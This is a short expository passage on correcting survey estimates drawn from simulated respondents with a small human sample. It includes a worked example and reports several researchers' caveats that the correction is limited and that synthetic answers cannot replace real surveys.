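For example, 70% of 10,000 simulated respondents might support a policy. If 58% of 200 people surveyed support it, but 68% of their simulated counterparts do, the corrected estimate is 70 + (58 − 68) = 60%. Similar methods exist for regression coefficients. Kutzner and colleagues report that Krsteski and colleagues found errors of 24% to 86% in population estimates from simulation alone, and that correction with a small human sample reduced these errors to below 5%.

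Robinson points out that this corrects only the chosen estimate and leaves open whether the rest of the data is valid. A researcher who corrects the average support for a policy still can't use the same simulated respondents to find out which other opinions its supporters hold. The correction also depends on real answers to the same question, so even with it, simulation can't replace surveys. Huang and colleagues, who develop methods for simulating surveys, write that synthetic answers must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions.
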